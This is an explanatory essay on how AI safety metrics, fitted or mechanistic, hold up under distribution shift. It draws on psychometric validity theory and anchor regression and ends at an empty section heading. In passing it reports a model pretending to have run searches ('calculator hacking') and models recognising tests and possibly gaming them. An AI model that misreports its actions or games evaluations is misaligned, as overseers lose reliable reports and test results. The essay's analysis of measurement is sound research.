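# Empirically Fitted and Mechanistically Grounded Safety Metrics under Distribution Shift

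## Two ways to build a safety metric, and what it means for one to degrade

A safety metric for an AI system is a number that should indicate how likely the system is to cause harm, or how much harm to expect. Developers use these metrics to decide whether to release a model, and regulators use them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to every model. Other safety metrics estimate how often a model fails in real use, or what its failures will cost in a year. Nearly all safety metrics rely on evidence from older systems, but the system being judged is usually new.

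That difficulty returns with every release. When the AI company Anthropic released the language model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it had to state how risky the model was. The *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the release, argues largely by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). The report says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new properties of concern. This argument is sensible if the tests mean the same thing for the new model as they did for the old one, which depends partly on how people built them. The makers of a metric can tune it until it matches outcomes on past systems, or calculate it from an explicit model of how a failure happens.

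### Fitted, calculated and counted

A fitted metric is, in its simplest form, a weighted sum of test results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b

Each x is a system's result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. To find the weights, the maker collects past systems with known test results and outcomes, and picks the values that bring S closest to the outcomes. The outcome has to be something people can observe, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion. They contrast it with a construct, such as trustworthiness, which people can measure only through proxies. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects its construct. The weights depend on how test results and outcomes go together in the past systems, whatever the reason, so a spelling test would get a large weight if the models that spelled badly had also been the harmful ones.

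A small example comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a set of "challenging prompts", requests from real use that had made earlier models misbehave, and related the failure rate on them to the failure rate in ordinary traffic:

log(real rate) = α · log(test failure rate) + β

Williams and colleagues fitted α and β separately for each kind of misbehaviour, using three older models of the GPT-5 series. On "non-violent wrongdoing", meaning help with illegal acts that involve no direct physical violence, those models failed on 11.4%, 16.3% and 7.7% of the test prompts. In real use the rates were 31.0, 23.6 and 13.2 per 100,000 replies. With these rounded figures α is about 0.8, so the forecast is a little over 40% lower for a model that fails half as often on the test. Three data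 points are weak evidence for two constants, and the line was built as a baseline that another method was meant to improve on.

A mechanistic metric is a failure probability that someone computes from measured parts. If harm requires event A, then B, then C, the calculation is

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and each factor needs its own measurement or estimate. The result can then go into a further product, with the number of occasions and the damage per failure, to give an expected loss. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, work through a case of this sort: what might a chatbot provider owe in a year because users trick the model into reproducing copyrighted text? They start from a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year. About 1% of queries look like jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a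 model's refusals, and that leaves 36,000. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6% of the copyright requests in a benchmark called HarmBench, so about 216 of the 36,000 would go wrong. Roughly 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, which makes 0.43 cases a year. At mean damages of $31,591 the expected bill is about $13,600, or $10,000 to the nearest power of ten, which is the precision Yu and colleagues claim for it.

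One factor is too high, because the 1% covers all jailbreak attempts, whatever the user wanted. A reader can see this and replace the figure without changing the others. Similarly, a provider with ten times the traffic would only need to change the traffic figure. Correcting the fitted line in the same way would require new outcome data. However, the chain covers only one route to harm, so it treats the risk from any other route as zero.

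Most metrics in practice combine fitted and mechanistic parts. Even in the copyright example, the 0.6% is a benchmark score, and using it assumes that real jailbreaks succeed about as often as the ones in HarmBench. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines the two more deliberately. Its risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. To find how AI changes those quantities, experts estimate what each would be if a model could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty. The structure is therefore mechanistic, but expert judgement links benchmark scores to the quantities, where a fitted metric would use past data. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this method to cyberattacks and biological risk, and for cyberattacks it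 also calibrates the model with public incident data, which is a form of fitting. For a metric like this, it is more useful to identify which links are fitted and which are modelled than to put one label on the whole.

One can also count failures directly, without a fitted link or a model of failure. A direct rate estimate is the failure rate in a sample that should resemble real use. Williams and colleagues use this as their main method. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, let the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. For non-violent wrongdoing by GPT-5.4, this gave an estimate of 12.0 per 100,000, and the rate after release was 11.4. However, this method can't measure failures that are too rare to show up in the sample. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about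 a 10% chance of containing one. A chain of parts can still give a figure for such failures if each part is common enough to measure.

### What can change after someone builds a metric

Statisticians use a broad definition of distribution shift. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, describes it as any change in the joint distribution of the features X and the label Y between an old and a new source of data. For a safety metric, X is the metric's input and Y is the outcome. How much trouble a shift causes depends on which part of the distribution changed. If only the overall share of bad outcomes changes, while bad cases and good cases each look as they did before, Bayes' theorem gives a correction once someone knows the new share. If the relation between X and Y changes in an unknown way, adjustment is hard in general. For AI systems, it helps to separate four changes.

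The inputs can change because users bring different requests, the model gets new tools, or seasons and world events alter what people ask. Williams and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. They repeated their count using WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, in place of recent traffic. The forecasts were still useful but less accurate, off by a factor of 2.44 on average compared with 1.75 for recent conversations.

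**The system measured.** A provider may replace a model with a successor that does the same job in a customer's software. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness audits, argues that an audit of the original model's bias towards people with an elite education is not an audit of its successor. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly argues that claims about the model's outputs need new evidence once the tested build has changed materially, but that task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow can often be reused. Both positions bear directly on arguments by comparison like the one for Opus 5, where the developer ran new tests but relied on an older model's grade to interpret them.

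A safety score can stay the same while its link to the outcome changes. The best-known cause is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the effect into four mechanisms, which do different amounts of damage.

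The mildest, regressional Goodhart, is unavoidable. Suppose the score M equals the true goal G plus random noise. Whoever selects for high M also selects for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected value of G at a given score is

E[G given M] = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

With equal variances, a model that scores three points above average is about one and a half points better. Selection still helps, but by less than the score suggests. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the score into a region where the old relation no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the score, or on something connected with it, in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example.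 If good answers tend to be longer because they are more informative, a learned score may reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper set this case aside because its models were too weak for such strategies. Models can now recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. A model must recognise a test before it can game it, but recognition is far from proof that it does.

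How bad this can get depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only the weak form of the law. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the very highest scores, and pushing the score up makes things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) extends the result to training, which concentrates on the versions of a model that score highest. Nobody can determine the shape of that tail from ordinary past data, because such data contain the fewest examples there.

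Mechanistically grounded metrics can have this problem too. If a developer trained a model on HarmBench's copyright prompts, the 0.6% in the liability chain would fall, and the expected bill would fall in proportion, whether or not real jailbreaks had become harder. The chain's other factors, such as traffic and the rate of legal action, would not change, though.

The OpenAI line shows how large the error from a broken link can be. GPT-5.4 failed on 0.0% of the test prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, only slightly lower than its predecessor's 13.2. These figures are not enough to tell whether the link had changed or the straight line had never held near zero. The second is possible because the three models used to fit the line all failed on between 7.7% and 16.3% of the prompts.

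GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour that its developers called "calculator hacking": the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. No fitted weight could have covered this, because no past system had done it, and a chain of events would have included it only if someone had imagined it beforehand. Counting can still pick up a new behaviour, because the transcripts contain it even when nobody has a category for it. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that an automated audit of their simulated replies would have caught calculator hacking before release. Most safety benchmarks are not designed to find new behaviours. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known risks with predetermined triggers and 2 look for unforeseen ones. A developer may also have to revise a grade it has already given after a model behaves unexpectedly. In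 the system card for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the alignment risk of catastrophic harm as "low" rather than "very low". The reason, which the company had discussed in its August 2026 risk report, is greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

### Three questions about degradation

"Degraded" can mean several things, and a metric may be useless for one purpose while it still serves another. Three questions separate them.

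A metric can still rank systems correctly after its absolute scores have become unreliable, and a buyer who wants the safer of two models needs only the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that absolute verdicts on unchanged models grew steadily harsher from 2023 to 2024. The models shared this drift, so comparing each one with a frozen reference model from the same period removed it. Someone who used the raw verdicts to measure quality would have wrongly concluded that the models were getting worse.

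*Are its predicted rates still right?* A threshold in dollars or deaths needs calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. We can measure the error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so the forecast of 0.7 against a real 11.4 is off by a factor of 16. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, either. A forecaster who predicts last year's average rate for every new model may come close each time but can't tell which model is safer.

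*Is the metric's failure visible?* In the same OpenAI study, the challenging prompts gave a 0.0% failure rate on extremism for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and both later models. In real use, the rate rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, to 2.0 per 100,000, and had reached 4.6 by GPT-5.4. Rates this low rest on few cases, but the test showed no change at all. OpenAI knows about the increase only because its researchers also counted failures in real traffic.

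So whether a metric degrades silently depends on what people check as well as on the metric. Williams and colleagues rerun their measurements after each release and look for missing categories, wrong directions and wrong rates. Murray and colleagues expect a similar check on risk models. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly figures show no rise, a review can follow. Both checks need observed outcomes. A mechanistic metric can sometimes give a warning before outcomes are available, because its parts can be measured separately. For example, a provider could see in its logs that jailbreaks had risen from 1% to 5% of queries. Measuring the parts gives no such warning about a route to harm that the metric omits.

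## Rival accounts of what makes a measurement valid

Psychologists have argued for about a century over what makes a test valid, because they too want to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary. Psychologists mainly disagree about whether a test needs only a record of good predictions or also a theory of what produces its scores. This disagreement bears on the choice between fitted and mechanistic metrics.

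The accounts differ on how to judge a hypothetical benchmark of 500 harmful requests, which scores a model by the share it refuses and which its makers offer as a measure of safety. Across a dozen past models, higher scores went with fewer harmful replies in real use (a correlation of −0.8). However, refusals drop sharply when testers reword the requests more mildly, and high-scoring models also refuse harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A developer now wants to use the score to clear a new model that, unlike the earlier ones, can operate a web browser.

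### Validity as prediction

On the older criterion view, a test is valid for whatever it predicts or, as the psychologist J. P. Guilford put it in 1946, for anything with which it correlates. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual procedure. The investigator gives people the test, independently measures the criterion for the same people, and correlates the two. The test's appearance doesn't matter. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

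By this standard the refusal benchmark is valid for predicting harmful replies from models like the dozen. Its sensitivity to alarming words doesn't count against it as long as the correlation holds. It may have no validity for another outcome, such as how often skilled attackers succeed. It can't be valid for "safety" in general, since that is not a criterion. In a 1950 defence of specific criteria, which Cronbach and Meehl discuss, Anne Anastasi called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion.

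A criterion may be no better than the test it is used to validate. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that treats counting the dots in a drawing as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", with a psychiatrist's rating as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter does not seem to be better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. The same problem arises when the criterion for a safety metric is harmful replies in real use, because a person or another model has to classify replies as harmful, and checking those classifications requires a further criterion.

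Some psychologists proposed a shortcut: if a new test predicts the scores on an established one, it can inherit the older test's record. This works only when the two are nearly interchangeable. If the new test correlates r with the old one, and the old one correlates s with the outcome, then the correlation between the new test and the outcome can lie anywhere in the range

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

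A new safety benchmark that agrees fairly well with an old one may still be almost useless for predicting harm. If the two benchmarks have a correlation of r = 0.8, and the old one has a correlation of s = 0.7 with harm, the new one's correlation with harm can be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99. Even with r = 0.95, the range is 0.44 to 0.89.

In defense of the criterion view, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen argued in 2007 that psychologists undervalue usefulness when they fold every kind of validity into the study of constructs. Salaudeen and colleagues argue similarly for AI that a score that reliably predicts the result a user needs may be valid for that use even if nobody agrees on what it measures. This is persuasive where outcomes are plentiful and easy to observe, but safety researchers usually have few models to work with. With only twelve models, a correlation of −0.8 has a 95% confidence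 interval from about −0.94 to −0.42. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, lists small samples, contaminated criteria and narrow ranges of scores among the reasons testers sometimes have to forgo a criterion study. A dozen models that all refuse more than 90% of requests would have at least two of these problems.

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl addressed cases in which no criterion is fully adequate. They argued that to explain what a construct is, one must state the laws in which it occurs. These laws connect constructs with each other or with things people can observe. Together, the laws form a system called a nomological network. A test gains support when predictions from the network come true.

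Their example is a test that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. It correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aim, which makes it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition. None of these results alone serves as the criterion.

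In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske recommended measuring several constructs by several methods each, because two tests may correlate simply by sharing a format. For the refusal benchmark, the constructs might be resistance to misuse and general reluctance to answer, and the methods might be a fixed list of prompts and free conversation with human testers. Suppose the benchmark score correlates 0.35 with refusals of harmful requests from human testers, but 0.75 with refusals of harmless questions from a fixed list. If the benchmark measured resistance to misuse, the first correlation should be higher than the second. It probably measures general reluctance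 or a reaction to the format instead.

The benchmark therefore does badly on this account, although it has predicted well. A model that resisted misuse would also refuse the mildly worded requests, and it would explain how to kill a process. Cronbach and Meehl give a rough way to calculate how much of a test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, a correlation of 0.40 between a creativity test and a test of arithmetic knowledge means that at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. By the same calculation, if the refusal benchmark's makers define resistance to misuse as independent of reluctance, the correlation of 0.75 would make at least 56% of the benchmark's reliable variance irrelevant.

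A test can also become more reliable than the criterion originally used to validate it. People first accepted the thermometer because it agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It then proved more consistent than touch, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why. People now trust a thermometer reading even when the object feels cooler. A safety metric fitted to poor human judgements could improve on them in the same way, but the case for trusting thermometers over touch rests partly on theory.

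Critics object that psychologists hardly ever have such a network. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, calls what they have "nomological sketchwork". In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers use networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Cronbach and Meehl admitted in 1955 that psychologists work with crude, half-explicit formulations. But they argued that even a vague network gives a construct whatever meaning it has, and that a test's maker must state the network clearly enough for others to reject it.

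Vagueness still causes a problem when a prediction fails, because the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. If a high-scoring model does a lot of harm, the benchmark's makers can blame the theory of how refusals prevent harm and keep the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl allow this kind of revision only if new data then support it.

### An attribute that causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. If intelligence does not exist, no pattern of correlations can make an IQ test a measure of it. They distinguish validity, a property of the test, from validation, the research done to find out whether the test has that property. Correlations with criteria and checks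 against a network of theoretical relations belong to validation. They also conclude that validity is not a matter of degree.

"Safety" probably fails the existence condition. How much harm a model does depends on its users and the safeguards around it, so probably no single attribute of the model corresponds to the word. A narrower attribute might exist, such as a tendency to decline requests that the model recognises as harmful. Researchers could test whether this tendency causes the scores by strengthening or weakening it, keeping the prompts the same, and checking whether the scores change. If the models only react to alarming words, the benchmark measures that reaction instead of the tendency.

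The correlation of −0.8 doesn't settle this. Perhaps the companies that train their models to refuse alarming words also run better filters on their servers. The filters would then prevent the harm, and the refusals would only be correlated with less harm. A benchmark could also measure the narrow tendency validly but predict harm poorly, for example if most harm came from models' mistakes on innocent tasks.

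This looks too lenient as a yes-or-no definition. If the tendency to decline harmful requests produced 5% of the variation in scores and alarming words produced the rest, the benchmark would apparently still count as valid. Borsboom answers that validity concerns only whether a test measures the right attribute, and that how well it does so is a separate question for psychometrics. That is consistent, but a developer deciding on a release needs to know how well the benchmark measures the attribute.

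The philosophical paper *Valid for What?* raises a more serious difficulty by questioning whether any causal account of validity can be independent of context. This doubt seems well founded for AI, since one model may refuse a prompt because it detects the harm and another because the prompt was in its training data. A defender could limit the claim of validity to a specified group of models under specified conditions, but would then have to check whether the test is still valid each time the models or conditions changed.

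### Validity as a judgement about interpretation and use

Messick defines validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on test scores, rather than as a property of the test itself. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) makes this idea more practical by having the user write out the argument that leads from test responses to a conclusion, including its assumptions, and then check whether each step is plausible. More ambitious claims need more support, and support for an interpretation is not enough to justify a use based on it.

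For the refusal benchmark the argument might run as follows:

1. The grader recognises refusals correctly.
2. The 500 prompts represent the harmful requests that matter.
3. A model that refuses them in the test also refuses them in use.
4. Those refusals prevent harm.
5. A score of 95% is therefore good enough for release.

Here, the benchmark's validity depends on what its results are used to support. The evidence might support the interpretation that a model refuses bluntly worded harmful requests, which needs little more than step 1, but fall well short of supporting a decision to release the model. Step 4 is easy to overlook, but if the user can get the same help from a search engine, the refusal prevents very little.

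Messick describes two general ways an interpretation can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out something important, as the benchmark leaves out long conversations and harmless requests. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score also reflects something it should not. One of Messick's examples is a reading test whose passage some readers already know, and a model trained on the prompts would have a similar advantage. Messick also asks whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct. In a simple average, perfect results on fraud can offset poor results on weapons.

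Messick also considers the consequences of testing when judging validity. If developers raised their scores by making models refuse ordinary medical questions, he would count this as evidence against the benchmark, because the harm comes from a gap in what it tests. He would treat bad effects that followed from an accurate score as a problem of social policy.

Many measurement specialists think validity now covers too much for one concept. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" refers to two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it. Borsboom similarly objects to a theory meant to cover scientific, political and ethical questions at once. Messick replies that values have been part of testing from the start. His reply is plausible for a benchmark whose makers call the score "safety". Kane partly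 answers Cizek's objection by holding that rejecting a use of a score does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation behind it.

Borsboom and Messick are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. Messick thinks that directly probing and modeling the processes behind people's responses may provide the most illuminating evidence. Both would therefore want to know why a model refused, though Messick would also ask whether the refusal score justified releasing the model.

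### The same benchmark after a shift

Suppose the new model with the browser scores 97%. Under the criterion view, the developer may read off the predicted rate of harm as long as the model belongs to the same population as the dozen models. This is the account that justifies a purely fitted metric. Under it, the developer can find out whether the population has changed only by collecting new outcomes, and for a new model those are available only after release, as they were for OpenAI's fitted line.

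Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar case, in which a counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured the test's correlation, and so must rely on a construct such as anxiety. A well-confirmed theory of resistance to misuse could likewise justify applying a fitted score to the browser model. The theory would be better supported if refusal scores had predicted harm in varied settings. Success in conversation, programming and image generation would give some reason to expect the same in browsing, and more reason than success in three kinds of conversation.

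They also report that a test has validity as a measure of thinking if coaching for it improves a pupil's thinking in school as well as the test score, and poor validity if coaching improves only the score. A developer who has trained a model on prompts similar to a benchmark's can make the same comparison by checking whether refusals have also improved in conversations that look nothing like the benchmark.

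Only the causal account requires a mechanism. The developer would have to show that the process that produced refusals in older models still produces them in the new one, and that the new model is not refusing because, say, it recognises the test. But this mechanism explains how an attribute produces a score, while a mechanistic safety metric needs one that explains how the model's behaviour leads to harm. A refusal score that was valid in Borsboom's sense could supply only one factor in a calculation of that harm.

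On Messick's and Kane's accounts, the new use needs fresh validation, whether the metric is fitted or mechanistic. Messick calls validity an evolving property and treats how far a score keeps its meaning across groups and settings as a permanently open question. Writing out the validity argument, as Kane proposes, reduces the work because it shows which evidence the developer can keep. The grader may still recognise refusals, but the prompts no longer represent the requests that matter, since none involves a browser, so the developer needs new evidence from that step of the argument onwards.

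### What benchmark makers report

Few AI benchmarks come with the evidence that any of these accounts requires. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for new language model benchmarks. Then 29 experts reviewed the 445 that qualified. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often aimed to measure contested concepts, such as "harmlessness".

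Test makers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of cases they relied entirely on easily obtained datasets, and in many more they did so in part (the paper's figures for these are inconsistent). Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score will not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

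Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a buyer can easily mistake a chance difference for a real difference in safety. For example, if one model refuses 97% of 500 prompts and another refuses 95%, the two-point gap could well be due to chance, because its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, assuming the two results are independent.

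About half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. Nearly as common as each other were two kinds of comparison: 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others of similar phenomena, which has the weakness of the shortcut described above, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. These counts describe what authors reported, so they concern validation in Borsboom's sense. A benchmark with no definition might still predict harm very well. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that may matter a great deal for release decisions.

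Salaudeen and colleagues try to make the psychologists' demands manageable by starting from the claim that a measurement is meant to support. Like Lissitz and Samuelsen, they reject treating every validity question as a question about constructs. Their framework has five kinds of validity: content (whether the test covers the relevant cases), criterion, construct, external (whether results hold in other settings) and consequential. How much work each kind requires depends on how far the claim goes beyond what was measured.

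On this account, three claims based on the refusal benchmark need different evidence. "The model refuses requests like these" mainly needs content validity, plus external validity if the claim extends to other settings. "The model will give fewer harmful replies in use" also needs criterion validity, which means data on real replies. "The model is safe" needs construct validity too, with convergent and discriminant evidence. For that, Salaudeen and colleagues would want a nomological network, though they note that nobody has yet worked out an explicit one for AI. They also suggest that the standard of evidence should rise with the possible harm, so a claim about reasoning in medical triage needs stringent conditions and independent replication, while a claim about puzzle games needs much less.

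## Which metric wins under which shift: a worked model and a test on sixteen prediction tasks

Whether a fitted or a mechanistic score will hold up for a new model depends on what has changed since someone built it. A small example with three variables makes this exact. Let Y be the harm an AI model does after release, on some standard scale. X is a measured cause of that harm, such as how much access users give the model to their files and accounts. Z is a symptom, such as how often the model misbehaves on a set of test prompts. Misbehaving on a test prompt hurts nobody, but it tends to go along with harm in use. Two equations connect the variables:

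Y = X + e

Z = Y + u

X, e and u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The term e covers all unmeasured causes of harm, and u is noise in the test. The second equation makes the test result Z an effect of later harm. This can't literally be true of a test run before release, but the calculation only needs Z to contain e.

### A cause, a symptom and two shifts

The mechanistic predictor uses the cause alone. It forecasts X and misses by e, so its mean squared error is 1.

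The fitted predictor uses whatever helped in past data, which includes the symptom. Anyone who knows X and Z can subtract one from the other to get e + u. Because e and u vary equally, the best guess is that half of this sum is e. The forecast is therefore

X + (Z − X)/2 = (X + Z)/2

The fitted predictor misses by (e − u)/2, so its mean squared error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. As long as nothing changes, that is half the mechanistic predictor's error. The fitted predictor also ranks models better, and its correlation with harm is 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the mechanistic one.

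Suppose the symptom moves by d while harm stays the same, so that Z = Y + u + d. This happens when developers train a model on prompts like those in the test, or when the model detects the test and behaves better in it. The mechanistic error is still 1. The fitted forecast is off by an extra d/2, which raises its error to 0.5 + d²/4. The mechanistic predictor has the lower error only when |d| exceeds √2, which is about 0.8 of the symptom's standard deviation of √3.

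Shifts of that size are plausible. With GPT-5.4, the failure rate on OpenAI's test prompts for non-violent wrongdoing fell to zero, a drop of about 1.8 standard deviations, while the rate in real use fell by only 0.2. These standard deviations are very rough because they come from just three older models, but the gap between 1.8 and 0.2 is large.

Even then, the fitted score may be good for ranking. If every model's symptom moves by the same d, the order of the models doesn't change, and the fitted predictor still ranks them better than the mechanistic one. For a buyer comparing models, the bigger risk is a d that differs between developers because some train on the test and others don't.

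The result is different if a new cause adds m to the harm, so that Y = X + e + m. For example, all new models might have a browser, which opens a route to harm that X does not measure. The mechanistic predictor misses all of m, so its error rises to 1 + m². The symptom rises with the harm, so the fitted forecast rises by m/2, and its error is 0.5 + m²/4, which is lower than the mechanistic predictor's error for any m.

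This advantage depends on the symptom responding to the new cause. If none of the test prompts involves a browser, Z doesn't contain m, and the fitted error is 0.5 + m², nearly as large as the mechanistic error. OpenAI's test for extremism had a similar weakness and missed the rise in real use. For a shift of size 2, the errors are as follows.

| What changes | Mechanistic error | Fitted error |
|---|---|---|
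| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| The measured cause moves | 1 | 0.5 |
| The symptom moves and harm does not | 1 | 1.5 |
| A new cause adds to harm and the symptom responds | 5 | 1.5 |
| A new cause adds to harm and the symptom does not respond | 5 | 4.5 |

A change in the measured cause, such as users giving models more access than before, damages neither predictor, because both forecasts move with it.

### The best predictor for the worst case

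The displaced symptom is an instance of a general result. Suppose a forecaster chooses weights for a list of features, and an opponent then changes the features in whatever way does the most damage. The opponent may change any feature by any amount, but can't touch the outcome directly or alter the mechanism that produces it. If the features include all the direct causes, the forecaster's best choice is the causal coefficients: each direct cause gets a weight equal to its effect, and everything else gets zero. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, write this for a linear system as

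b_causal = argmin_b max_{F ∈ 𝓕} E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

Here X is the list of features and b is the list of their weights. 𝓕 is the set of all distributions that interventions on the features can produce, and E_F is the average under one such distribution, F. The inner maximum finds the worst shift for a given set of weights, and "argmin" picks the weights that make this maximum smallest.

The three-variable example shows why. Each forecast has the form bX + wZ. If w is not zero, the opponent can make the error as large as they like by choosing an extreme value of Z. If w is zero, the error is (1 − b)X + e, and the opponent can do the same with X unless b is 1. The forecast X is therefore the only one with a limit on its error, which is 1.

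*Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces the underlying idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who realised in 1943 that the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other things change. The result holds only if the shift neither acts directly on Y nor changes the mechanism between the features and Y. Forecasters may leave out a cause only if, like e, it is independent of the measured causes and has the same distribution after the shift. The browser that adds m to everyone's harm does not meet these conditions, so the result does not protect the mechanistic predictor in that case.

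The opponent also has to be very powerful. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Nicolai Meinshausen showed that for a linear mechanism, the causal solution is the only one when interventions of any strength can act on every variable except Y. Against a weaker opponent, other weights may do better.

### When the shift has a limit

Real shifts are seldom unlimited. Suppose the builder of a metric knows that the symptom will move by at most D, and uses the forecast (1 − w)X + wZ. The worst-case error is (1 − w)² + w²(1 + D²), which is smallest when

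w = 1/(2 + D²)

With D = 0, this gives the fitted predictor, with half the weight on the symptom. With D = 2, the best weight is 1/6 and the worst-case error is 0.83, lower than for the mechanistic predictor (1) or the original fitted one (1.5). The best weight shrinks towards zero as D grows but never reaches it. So if the shift really does stay within D, putting some weight on the symptom always gives a lower worst-case error than putting none.

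The builder of a metric usually won't know D, or which features are symptoms. Anchor regression, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, learns the compromise from past data that fall into groups, such as hospitals, years or batches of an experiment. The grouping variable is the anchor. With groups, the method chooses the weights that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + (γ − 1) × (sum over groups of group size × squared mean error in the group)

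At γ = 1 the second part disappears, leaving ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises weights that work on average but predict too high in one group and too low in another. In a linear system, the fitted weights also minimise the worst-case error over shifts that go in the same directions as the differences the anchor produced in the training data and are up to about √γ times as large.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a feature X whose true effect on Y is 1. A hidden variable H raises both X and Y, so least squares gives X too much weight. After training, an intervention shifts X by t. The mean squared errors below follow from their equations.

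| Method | Weight on X | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 2 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Causal coefficient | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error for every t, but least squares has lower error than it for shifts below 2, and anchor regression has lower error than it for shifts below about 3.5. When the shift affects H instead of X, the causal coefficient does worse than the other methods at every shift size. This matches the browser case, because H is an unmeasured cause of Y.

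The makers of a safety metric could use a model's developer or generation as the anchor. The guarantee would then cover larger versions of the differences already seen between developers or generations, but not new kinds of difference. With only a dozen past models, each group would also be so small that its mean error would be mostly noise.

### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

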